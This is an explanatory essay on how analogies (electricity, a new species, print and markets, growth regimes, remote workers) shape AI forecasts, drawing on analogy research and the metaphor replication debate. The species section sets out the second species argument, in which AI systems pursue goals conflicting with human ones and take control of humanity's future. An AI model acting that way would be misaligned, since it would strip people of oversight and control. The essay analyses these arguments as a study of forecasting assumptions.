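# Analogies and Hidden Assumptions in Forecasts About AI

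## Mental models, analogies and hidden assumptions

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, or what will happen as a result. Governments and companies plan around such forecasts, but experts who know the same facts often make very different ones, partly because nobody has seen advanced AI arrive before. Forecasters therefore reason from things they know, such as earlier technologies, the human brain or trends on a graph, and each comparison relies on assumptions they may never state. Psychologists have studied this kind of reasoning in the laboratory for more than forty years, mostly with problems unrelated to AI.

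Few people in 2026 would dispute that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write long, original and fitting answers on a very wide range of subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of why people see human qualities in machines, counts them among the first artefacts able to do this. Two people who accept this fact might still disagree about how soon companies will let such systems run whole departments. One expects it within a few years, because a new employee who could talk that well about every part of the business would soon be in charge of something, and this person expects the same of the machine. The other expects a long wait, because a machine can be superb at one task and useless at the next, as a pocket calculator is.

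Neither has mentioned the premise they disagree on, which is whether abilities that occur together in people also occur together in machines. In a person, fluent and sensible talk is good evidence of understanding and judgement. Whether the same is true of a language model is a separate question, which more facts about how well the models write will not settle. Ordinary wording can also imply an answer without anyone noticing. Writing that a chatbot "says" Paris is the capital of France already treats it as a speaker, and Freire and colleagues warn that even experts use language that assumes the understanding in dispute.

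### The basic terms

Each of these two people has a *mental model* of the machine, a simplified picture of how it works that they use to predict what it will do. Many mental models come from analogies. An *analogy* is an inference that because two things are alike in some respects, they are alike in another. The familiar case is the *source* (psychologists also say "base"), and the unfamiliar case is the *target*. For example, the psychologist Dedre Gentner notes in *Analogy* (2025) that people often think of electric current as flowing water. Here water is the source and current is the target. A *hidden assumption* is a premise that a forecast needs but does not state, often because the forecaster has not noticed it.

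Forecasters take the *inside view* when they work from the details of the case at hand, such as how the models learn or what computing power costs, and the *outside view* when they ask what happened in similar cases. The past cases they judge similar form the *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Because choosing a reference class requires judging similarity, the outside view is also subject to the difficulties of analogy.

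A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated ability. It is best given as a probability distribution (say, a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one) rather than a single date. Many timelines concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), here meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so two people who give different dates for AGI may disagree only about what the term means.

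### How an analogy produces a prediction

Most later research on analogy builds on or disputes the theory in Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which uses the comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system as an example. The theory depends on a distinction between attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to one thing (the sun is yellow), while a relation holds between things (a planet revolves around the sun). Some relations connect other relations. The most useful of these is cause, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve.

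Someone who hears the atom compared to the solar system first matches the objects, sun with nucleus and planet with electron. The listener then drops the objects' attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, and keeps only some of the relations between them. For example, the sun is both hotter and more massive than the planet. These two relations have the same form, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. The order of these steps can vary in practice.

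Gentner explains the difference by what she calls systematicity. People prefer relations that belong to a connected system over relations that stand alone. In the solar system, distance, attraction, relative mass and the matter of which body circles which all depend on one another. Weaken the attraction and the distance grows. Make the planet heavier than the sun, and the sun will circle the planet. The dependence can be put in one line:

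F = G × m(sun) × m(planet) / R² = m(planet) × a(planet) = m(sun) × a(sun)

Here F is the force between the two bodies, G the gravitational constant, R the distance between them, m mass and a acceleration. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more and orbits the heavier one. Temperature isn't in the equation, so the analogy leaves out "hotter than". For the atom, electrical attraction between charges replaces gravity between masses, and the rest of the structure stays the same.

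The prediction comes from completing the pattern. A listener who knows only that the nucleus is heavy and attracts the electron can infer from the solar system that the electron revolves around the nucleus because of that attraction. Psychologists call these completions *candidate inferences*, and Gentner lists the checks they must still pass: the pairing must be consistent throughout, the inference must not contradict what one already knows about the target, and, where there is a practical goal, the inference should bear on it. The atom shows why these checks are needed. By the classical physics of the early twentieth century, an orbiting electron should radiate its energy away and fall into the nucleus almost at once, and physicists eventually abandoned the idea of orbits. The analogy was well built, but finding where it failed took knowledge of atoms that studying the solar system could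 not supply.

An analogy can help fill in what we don't know about a thing when it rests on *relational similarity*, meaning that the parts of the two things act on one another in similar ways. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Their shapes, sizes and materials don't affect the strength of the comparison. Gentner calls a match in attributes alone, such as between a sunflower and the sun, a "mere appearance" match. Because a forecast is about what a thing will do, a similar appearance helps only to the extent that things that look alike also work alike.

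### Which comparisons come to mind

People mostly fail to recall a good analogy even when they have one in memory, which suggests that they don't search their memories for relational similarity. The classic evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), which gave students a puzzle about a tumour. A doctor has rays that will destroy the tumour at full strength, but they will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in. Weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of a control group of 50 found it.

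Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that a large force will set off the explosives but a small one will not. He divides his army and sends a small group down each road so that they all arrive together. The two problems share a structure, although rays and soldiers look nothing alike. Among students who read the story and were told it might contain a hint, 76% proposed the converging rays, some of them only in part.

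The hint mattered a great deal. In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorise the general's story and two irrelevant ones, as if for a memory test, and then gave them the tumour problem. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who were told nothing. The experimenters suspected that only one of those 3 had really noticed the connection. Both groups recalled the story equally well, so forgetting cannot explain the gap. With no irrelevant stories to memorise, 43% of 37 students solved the problem before any hint, and 76% had solved it after one. The groups were small and worked on a single puzzle, and Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising too far, but the difference is large and later studies found the same failure to think of a relevant story unprompted.

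Two less famous results from the same paper are at least as relevant to forecasting. Students who had read the general's story with a hint were more likely to find the analogous answer, but they offered fewer ideas of other kinds, 1.17 on average against 2.12 in the control group. Students also transferred bad ideas. In one experiment they had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Of those 24, 10 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, which would not spare the healthy tissue, compared with 3 of the other 21 students.

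People mostly recall past cases that resemble the current one on the surface. The usual explanation is that each feature of the current case reminds them of other cases with the same feature, whereas they can notice shared relations only by comparing the two cases, after the past one has already come to mind. Some psychologists objected that experiments with memorised stories don't reflect ordinary thinking well, and showed that people produce many more analogies when they are trying to win an argument. Gentner describes a study by Trench and Minervino that addressed this objection by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue a case by analogy, and each case had the same structure as an episode in one of the films. 70% of participants used the film when the case also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did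 not.

Choosing analogies by surface similarity often works in ordinary life, because things that look alike often work alike. As people gain expertise in a field, they also get better at recalling cases that share a structure. It is unclear how much this expertise helps with forecasts about AI, where a forecaster may know AI well but not the field the analogy comes from, or the reverse.

Superficial similarities can also sway people's judgement when they are irrelevant to the question. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In a third study, 42 political science students recommended how to resolve an imaginary international crisis, and irrelevant resemblances to past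 events changed their recommendations. The samples are small, but the comparisons influenced even sportswriters and coaches, whose work requires them to know football.

### Choosing between comparisons

A forecaster usually has more than one comparison to choose from, but the experiments so far leave out that choice. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* describes an experiment that includes it, with 199 business-school students and eight language models (512 model trials in all). Participants read the tumour story and a story about dolphins that illustrates survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be counted. They then faced either a factory's supply problem, which called for the tumour solution (split up, then converge), or a personnel problem, which called for spotting survivorship bias.

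The students missed most of the good analogies. Without a hint, 3 of the 48 students given the factory problem used the tumour story, and 13 of the 59 given the personnel problem used the dolphin story. But they seldom used a story that didn't fit. Nobody used the dolphin story for the factory problem, and only 4 students used the tumour story for the personnel problem. With a hint, 70% to 75% of the analogies they used were the right ones, though they still found the right one in only 20% to 40% of the cases where it applied.

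Unlike the students, the language models almost never missed the fitting story when given a hint, and they often applied the other one as well. The "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, solved 60% to 100% of the problems with a hint, compared with 9% and 37% for the students on the two problems. The models in the experiment, among them GPT-4 and o3-mini, are now far behind the best available, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. Another language model marked the answers.

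When the weaker models misapplied a story to the personnel problem, they mostly relied on surface similarities, turning the "targeted beams" of the tumour story into "targeted training programs". The reasoning models more often built a coherent but wrong causal explanation. They repeatedly reasoned from the splitting of the beam to the conclusion that each department should have its own training, which sounds sensible but misses the bias in the evidence. An analogy can therefore be relational, detailed and consistent, and still be wrong for the problem.

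### Whether a single word can do it

Many comparisons in public debate are metaphors of a word or two, with no supporting argument. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether such brief metaphors can change what people recommend. In their first experiment, 485 students read a report on rising crime in an invented city. The statistics were the same for everyone, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half that it was a virus infecting it. Those who read the beast version were more likely to recommend catching and jailing criminals, while those who read the virus version were more likely to recommend investigating causes and reforming schools and welfare.

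Online follow-up experiments narrowed down how this might work. Changing the word "beast" to "virus" in the opening sentence was enough to produce the effect. There was no effect when people thought of a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report without the metaphor, so the word seems to work only as part of the comparison. The metaphor also influenced what further information people wanted to look at, but only when it came at the start of the report, not at the end after the facts. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor works by shaping how people take in what follows. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, readers generally pointed to the crime figures. In later experiments, which Thibodeau and Boroditsky published as *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the effect appeared even in people who could not remember which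 metaphor they had read.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and could not reproduce the metaphor's effect. They added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem") and, in two of the experiments, asked for people's preferences before the reading as well as after. They also tried versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have implicitly extended the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. The first three experiments could have missed a small effect, so the researchers made the fourth large enough to detect one.

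Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new surveys and two new experiments. They argued that public opinion on crime had shifted since their original work, so sorting answers into "enforcement" and "reform" no longer measured the same thing. With updated measures, they reported, the metaphors still had an influence. After this exchange, the effect of one word looks small at best and depends on how researchers measure it. The exchange also weakens the most striking part of the original finding, that readers credited the statistics and did not notice the metaphor's influence. If the metaphor had no effect, those readers were right. The claim that calling AI a "tool" or a "mind" changes people's forecasts relies on an effect that researchers have had trouble reproducing even for crime. There is much stronger evidence that people overlook good analogies and choose ones with surface similarities.

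### Why forecasters do not see their own models

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the US Central Intelligence Agency, argued at length in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that people fail to notice their own mental models. The book is for analysts who have to predict what foreign governments will do from partial and ambiguous reports. Heuer called an established mental model a *mind-set* and thought analysts needed one, because nobody can sort a stream of reports without some prior idea of what matters.

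Mind-sets cause trouble, according to Heuer, because they form quickly and change slowly. An analyst forms a picture from a little early evidence and then interprets each new report in light of it, so even an ambiguous report seems to confirm it. Heuer drew on an experiment in which people tried to recognise photographs that started out of focus and slowly sharpened. People who started with a very blurred image needed a clearer picture to recognise it than people who started with a less blurred one, apparently because they had made early guesses and held on to them. People are aware of the results of their thinking but hardly at all of the process, so the mind-set seems to the analyst to be simply what the evidence shows.

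Heuer added that long experience can make this worse. An analyst new to a country sometimes sees a gradual change that colleagues with ten years on the subject have missed because they fitted each step into their old picture. This seems to conflict with the finding that experts are better at retrieving cases by their structure, but both may well be true. Expertise can bring better comparisons to mind while making it harder to notice the one already in use.

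## Identifying the comparison behind a forecast about AI

Forecasters who do not notice their own mental model cannot state it, so readers have to work it out. Knowing which comparisons people use helps. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in *AI Is Like…* (2023). Some concern what AI is (a brain, an alien mind) or how it works (a parrot, an optimiser). Others concern how people relate to it, what they use it for, or how it affects its surroundings, as when critics compare it to pollution. Members of the public who supplied comparisons for *From tools to thieves* (2025) likened AI to a wolf in sheep's clothing, a fairy godmother, a know-it-all friend and the industrial revolution.

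Specialists use metaphors just as freely. In *The Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted that AI researchers describe programs as "agents" with "knowledge" and "goals" that "learn" from "rewards". She argued that these metaphors affect research and law as well as conversation. For example, people who think of a language model as a mind tend to give it exams written for humans and interpret its scores as they would a human's.

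Most of these comparisons imply too little about the future to produce a forecast. Forecasters regularly base predictions on five of them, and end up with very different expectations about how fast AI will change the world, where it will stop and what could go wrong.

### A general-purpose technology like electricity

A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use and improve across most of the economy. The best-known forecast that compares AI to such technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world as those did, through people and institutions and over decades, and they reject the habit of treating it as something like a separate species. They offer this thesis as a description of today's AI,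 a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products on it, such as code editors. Individuals start to use the products. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of them. Economists call this spread of a technology into use, with the changes it requires, *diffusion*. Narayanan's World Bank slides on the paper give a different measure for each stage: benchmark scores for methods, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys of early use, and economic statistics for the last stage. Someone who treats a benchmark score as a forecast of economic change ignores the three stages that follow the development of a method.

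Each stage also has its own speed limit. Products lag behind methods because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably. Users take time to learn, and they hold back where mistakes would be serious. Reorganising firms and rewriting laws takes longest, as it did with electricity, which factories took about forty years to use fully. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan expected this last stage to take decades for AI and thought it had not really started, even in software engineering, which took up AI early. Early figures on use fit this view. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are more than two years old, so they are a better guide to where diffusion started than to its present speed.

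*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's restatement of their position, mainly argues that most of these limits lie outside the models, so better models would not remove them. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where a new treatment needs clinical trials that often involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. Computation cannot make the patients respond sooner. Other limits come from the problem itself. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a surprising number of important tasks are like that. They predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

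News from the laboratories should therefore hardly change Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. When the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they suggested that some of these new sympathisers had not understood the thesis. They added that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either. This makes the forecast steady, but a reader who wants to check it has to watch hospitals, law firms and labour statistics, where evidence arrives slowly.

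They discuss the risks of accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend). They expect people to stay in control with fairly ordinary methods, such as monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each system only the permissions it needs. In their view, the most likely harms resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, above all inequality. They therefore recommend resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb unforeseen shocks.

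In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman reduced the essay's assumptions to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans supervising AI even when it is tempting to remove them. Newman contrasts AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for about twenty years because engineers could find out what goes wrong only by testing on real roads. The slow forecast should hold for the parts of the economy that resemble driving, but we can't learn how large those parts are from the comparison with electricity.

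*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that a slow start makes AI a normal technology, continuous with what came before. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong. They think this more likely if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the better AI speeds it up further. They describe what they regard as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it.

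Forecasters who agree that AI resembles earlier technologies may still disagree about which one it resembles. In the title of a 2025 paper, economists at the US Federal Reserve asked whether generative AI is a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope (the paper appears in the reading list *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, 2025). The light bulb gave people a one-off gain, which stopped growing once everyone had one. The dynamo, which generates electric current, made a series of further inventions possible. The microscope helped scientists make discoveries faster. A forecaster could call all three normal technologies, but each comparison would lead to a different forecast of economic growth.

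### A new and more capable species

Some forecasters reject comparisons with any past technology. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein introduced an interview with Narayanan by asking whether AI is instead a new species that will transform society so completely that such comparisons fail.

The argument starts from what humans did to other large animals. People are slower than horses and much weaker than gorillas, but as people spread across the world, many of the largest animals on several continents died out. Scientists still debate how much hunting and climate each contributed, but the extinctions did not require people to hate the animals. Gorillas survive today where people leave them enough forest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argued that humanity's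 fate would depend in the same way on a machine much more intelligent than people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo turned the comparison into an explicit argument, which he called the second species argument. Its four steps are that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human goals, and that they will gain control of humanity's future as a result. Listing the steps is useful because most people who doubt the conclusion accept some steps and reject others, and the gorilla comparison doesn't show which.

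Forecasters who use the species comparison make their strongest predictions about risk. They warn that humans could permanently lose control, even without malice, if a more capable party has other plans for the same land and resources. They see no reason for progress to stop near the human level, since human intelligence is only the level evolution happened to reach. The comparison implies almost nothing about speed. Humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the world, and nobody expects AI to follow that schedule. A forecaster who also gives a date must have taken it from somewhere else, such as a trend on a graph or an argument about recursive self-improvement.

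The prediction depends on the assumption that greater intelligence leads to power over those who have less of it. Narayanan disputes this by arguing that a visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, although their brains are no better than the visitor's. He attributes the difference to accumulated learning and tools, and sees AI as one more tool for people to use. But a gorilla, unlike the ancient visitor, could not go to school and catch up. Comparing modern people with ancient people suggests that power comes from culture, while comparing people with gorillas suggests that it comes from the brain that makes culture possible. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the gap between people and future AI will be more like the gap between modern and ancient people or the gap between people and gorillas.

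The two cases also differ in an important way, because developers build AI systems, test them, and decide which ones to keep, while gorillas did none of this with the first humans. People who find the argument convincing reply that developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, and so cannot simply choose what the systems will aim at. If they are right, the step about conflicting goals depends on facts about training methods, and the history of mammals has little bearing on those.

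### A cultural technology like print or the market

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject both electricity and the intelligent agent as models for AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they compare large models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. A cultural technology such as print gives people access to what others have found out. A social technology such as a market condenses what many people know into something simple enough to act on. When a drought raises the price of flour, a baker can use less flour without knowing about the drought.

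Such summaries permanently leave out detail, and a price or an election result is useful for that reason. On this view, a large model summarizes the text and pictures on the internet in a similar way. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. That person is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. The chatbot seems like a character because people find large impersonal systems hard to think about and have always told stories about them instead.

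Farrell and colleagues think AI's potential impact looks larger when it is seen as a cultural technology, and they note that better printing in the eighteenth century played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They predict a pattern of strengths and conflicts but give no dates. Models should be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. They may make culture more uniform, although people could also design them to bring different perspectives together. Companies that distribute information will want to get it cheaply from the people who produce it, and a few owners of very large models would be in a strong position to do so.

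The risks come from people trusting a summary too much. Before 2008, for example, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability was building. Earlier societies dealt with such problems by creating new institutions, such as peer review and libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Farrell and colleagues stress that these took long and deliberate effort.

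Their firmest claim about limits is that adding data and computing power to current designs will not turn large models into intelligent agents. They allow that some future system might be an intelligent agent, but they think it is far off. The hidden assumption is that a system trained on records of human activity will remain a summary of those records. In its simple form, this assumption is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in early 2025. Companies now sell coding agents that carry out tasks, and Narayanan observes that AI does much better on work with checkable results. On such work, a model can learn from its own successes and failures as well as from what people wrote.

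In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi nevertheless still argue that treating large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own is a category mistake. They could answer the example of coding agents by saying that these programs pursue aims people gave them. This distinction matters little for predictions about jobs, because an agent can do a programmer's work equally well whether or not its aim is its own. It matters much more for the second species argument, which requires systems whose goals conflict with those of the people who run them.

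### A change in the rate of growth, like the industrial revolution

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides two million years of estimated world output into three phases (hunting, farming and industry). The economy grew roughly a hundred times faster in each phase than in the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that another phase might begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days rather than years. This inference assumes that the pattern will continue and uses no knowledge of how AI works. The pattern is based on only two earlier changes in growth rate, and most of the output figures are rough estimates.

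Growth theory adds a mechanism. A standard equation for an economy's output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, A measures how productively people combine the two, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling the machines alone less than doubles the output, because each worker can make good use of only so many. Investors can build more machines but they can't build more people, so investment by itself runs into diminishing returns. Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. The same investment then supplies both K and L, and the equation reduces to

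Y = A × K

If people invest a share s of output each year, a share δ of the machines wears out each year, and each machine produces output A, capital grows at the rate s × A − δ. This rate no longer falls as machines accumulate. If the machines also do the research that raises A, the growth rate keeps rising. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Tom Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent world rate.

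Research matters so much here because artificial researchers could offset two trends that the economist Matt Clancy describes at the start of *What if we could automate invention?*. Scientific and technological progress seems to be getting harder, and population growth is slowing, which in time limits the number of researchers.

A forecaster who uses this comparison expects little change for a while and then an enormous amount. Growth is limited by physical inputs such as energy and materials. The most obvious risk is to income, because human labour has dropped out of the equation Y = A × K and people who live on wages would depend on whoever owns the machines. The comparison leaves open whether the machines would have their own goals, so someone can expect explosive growth without sharing the fears of those who compare AI to a species.

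The prediction depends on machines doing *all* the work that output requires. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that progress may depend on whichever essential tasks are hardest to improve, however well everything else goes. A little arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. If a fraction f of a job becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

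1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with, and that the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what gets delivered. If coding became instantaneous, f, the share of the work that is sped up, would be 1/3, and the whole job would go 1.5 times faster. A tenfold gain requires f to be at least 0.9, and a hundredfold gain requires 0.99. Two forecasters who agree that AI will automate "nearly everything" can therefore predict gains that differ tenfold if one means 90% and the other means 99%.

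The formula assumes that people go on doing the slow tasks in the same way. They might instead find a way around those tasks or do without them, and growth theory cannot rule this out. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, the economist Alexander Oettl (2026) attributes the very different conclusions of two leading economic views of AI and scientific discovery to their assumptions about the knowledge production function, the equation that relates research effort to new ideas. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the bottleneck objection in more practical terms. Even if models improve quickly, automating the economy means getting through court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political resistance, and the essay warns against dismissing these obstacles by citing competitive pressure. This part of the objection to explosive growth repeats the comparison with electricity.

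### A tireless remote worker

Many forecasts from people in and around the AI companies use a more familiar comparison, likening AI systems to people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an AI system that joins a company the way a new employee does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Newman cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google might one day make a million copies of AI equivalents of its star engineers, with the same skill and judgement.

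The comparison between AI and an employee is strongest as a reply to the argument from electricity. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electric motors paid off, because a motor can't adjust itself to a factory as a good employee can. Offices already have email accounts, managers, training manuals and contracts for remote workers, and an AI system that could use all of these would need little new organisation. Newman includes this among the likely replies to Narayanan and Kapoor: AI may be flexible enough to fit itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to change the job. Narayanan rejects the phrase "drop-in replacement" because the equivalent attempt with electricity failed. The disagreement is about whether the AI or the workplace has to adapt, and the history of motors settles it only if AI, like a motor, can't adjust itself.

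People who picture AI as a worker expect rapid change once the system is good enough, since a company can copy software much faster than it can recruit. They expect AI to fall short where a remote worker would, at tasks that require a body or a legal signature. The risks they name, mass unemployment and disloyal staff with access to everything, are ones that an employee or a manager would fear. But someone can picture AI as a worker without expecting unlimited speed. Amodei thought that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and he gave slow experiments and human institutions as reasons not to expect faster progress.

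The comparison assumes that an AI system that can do the impressive parts of a job can also do the rest, as a person usually can. Narayanan's research group tested this by measuring reliability separately from accuracy in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A system that completes 70% of tasks correctly may succeed every time on the same 70%, so that a company can hand those tasks over to it, or it may fail on a random 30%, so that someone has to check everything. Narayanan reports that none of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguished between these two cases.

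The standard cautionary example is a forecast about radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. The number of radiologists has since grown. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, so a system could match a person at each task on the list and still not replace the person. His explanation is surprising because it doesn't credit radiologists with some ability that AI lacks.

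In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) openly states the opposite assumption, and sees only one fundamental disagreement left, which is whether AI can come to do everything a human can do, but better. Where AI lacks a skill, companies can pay people to record themselves using it and add the recordings to the next round of training. This mechanism is plausible, so anyone who declares a particular task safe from AI bears some burden of proof. But it works less well for knowledge that people cannot easily show on a recording, and it doesn't change laws that require a human to sign.

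### Signs of a comparison in the text

A reader can usually identify the comparison behind a forecast, even when the author never mentions one. The evidence is in the words the author uses for what AI does, the units the author uses to measure it, and the past cases the author mentions.

| Comparison | Words | Units | Past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | adopt, diffuse, integrate | decades; share of firms or working hours | factories, the PC, the internet |
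| Species | want, outsmart, escape | ability relative to humans | gorillas, mammoths |
| Cultural technology | summarise, transmit, reproduce | who has access, who owns, who gets paid | print, markets, bureaucracies |
| Growth regime | take off, accelerate, explode | growth rates, doubling times | farming, the industrial revolution |
| Remote worker | hire, onboard, delegate | headcount; hours a person would need | employees, interns, star engineers |

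Words are the weakest of the three. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the terms people use for computer systems distort their understanding, but the experiments on crime metaphors give little reason to expect such a large effect from a single word. Many terms also have a technical meaning that doesn't imply a comparison. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) cites "rewards", "learning" and "policies", which helped researchers move ideas between the study of animals and the study of machines without confusing the two. An engineer who writes that a model "learned from rewards" may only be describing an algorithm.

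Units are better evidence, because they enter the calculation. A forecaster who measures AI systems in workers will add them to the existing workers, while one who counts working hours spent with AI will look for a percentage. Past cases are also good evidence, especially when they are all of the same kind. The possible obstacles a forecaster mentions help too, since someone who mentions only computing power probably has a different picture in mind from someone who mentions only regulators.

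A reader can then replace the comparison with another and see which sentences still seem true. If "the company will employ a million AI researchers" becomes "the company will own a very large automatic laboratory", the sentence still describes something very large, but it is no longer obvious that the laboratory does a million times what one researcher does. Sentences that stop being convincing relied on the comparison. This is only a rough check, and it can find an assumption but not show whether it is true.

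The questions here are narrower than those people usually ask about metaphors. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024) examines descriptions of ChatGPT for use in teaching, including what feelings each metaphor evokes and whether its view of AI is positive or negative. A forecaster's feelings may explain why a comparison appealed to them, but the diagnostic should put an optimist and a pessimist together if both picture AI as a new species.

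Some forecasts use a comparison that is not one of the five. Sinha quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". The word "wins" suggests a race, in which the first to cross the finishing line takes the prize. The claim is therefore true only if some particular level of AI ability brings the benefits to whoever reaches it first. Narayanan denies that any such level exists, because the benefits depend on what a country does with AI afterwards. If he is right, a country that is first gains only what its lead brings while it lasts.

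The comparison is less obvious in a passage on recursive self-improvement by the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* (2026). Ball reports that the major American AI companies "have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering operations". He expects their effective "workforces" to grow from the single-digit thousands over the next year or two. Although "automating" is a word for what machines do, Ball measures the growth in workers, so his forecast relies on comparing AI to remote workers. His quotation marks around "workforces" suggest that he knows he is making a comparison.

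The headcount rests on the assumption that each additional AI researcher contributes about as much as an additional human one. This could be wrong for at least two reasons. Copies of one model may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, and all researchers, human or AI, share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. Counting completed experiments instead of workers might give a much smaller figure for the same automation. The newsletter introduces the passage by announcing that "the intelligence explosion has begun", which is the language of a growth regime. A reader who sees that sentence first has already accepted a second comparison, to growth that feeds on itself, before reaching Ball's forecast.

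The comparison in Narayanan's 2026 keynote seems easier to identify because he announces it, but it changes during the talk. At first he measures change in decades, and his cases are factories, cash machines, radiologists and translators, all of which fit a comparison with electricity or machinery in general. When he turns to who will be in charge, he suggests that knowledge workers will be like crane or forklift operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting.

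The comparison with electricity cannot support the prediction that people will stay in control of AI, because electricity never made decisions that people might have wanted to make themselves. The comparison with a crane supports it only if future AI systems still need an operator. If AI is instead compared to an experienced colleague, the person may still be in control, but because of rules about who reports to whom, which people could relax. Narayanan partly accepts this, because he presents human control as something people will have to work for. The prediction that AI will spread slowly and the prediction that people will stay in control of it therefore need separate evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept the first prediction while doubting the second.

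## Testing whether one analogy supports its prediction

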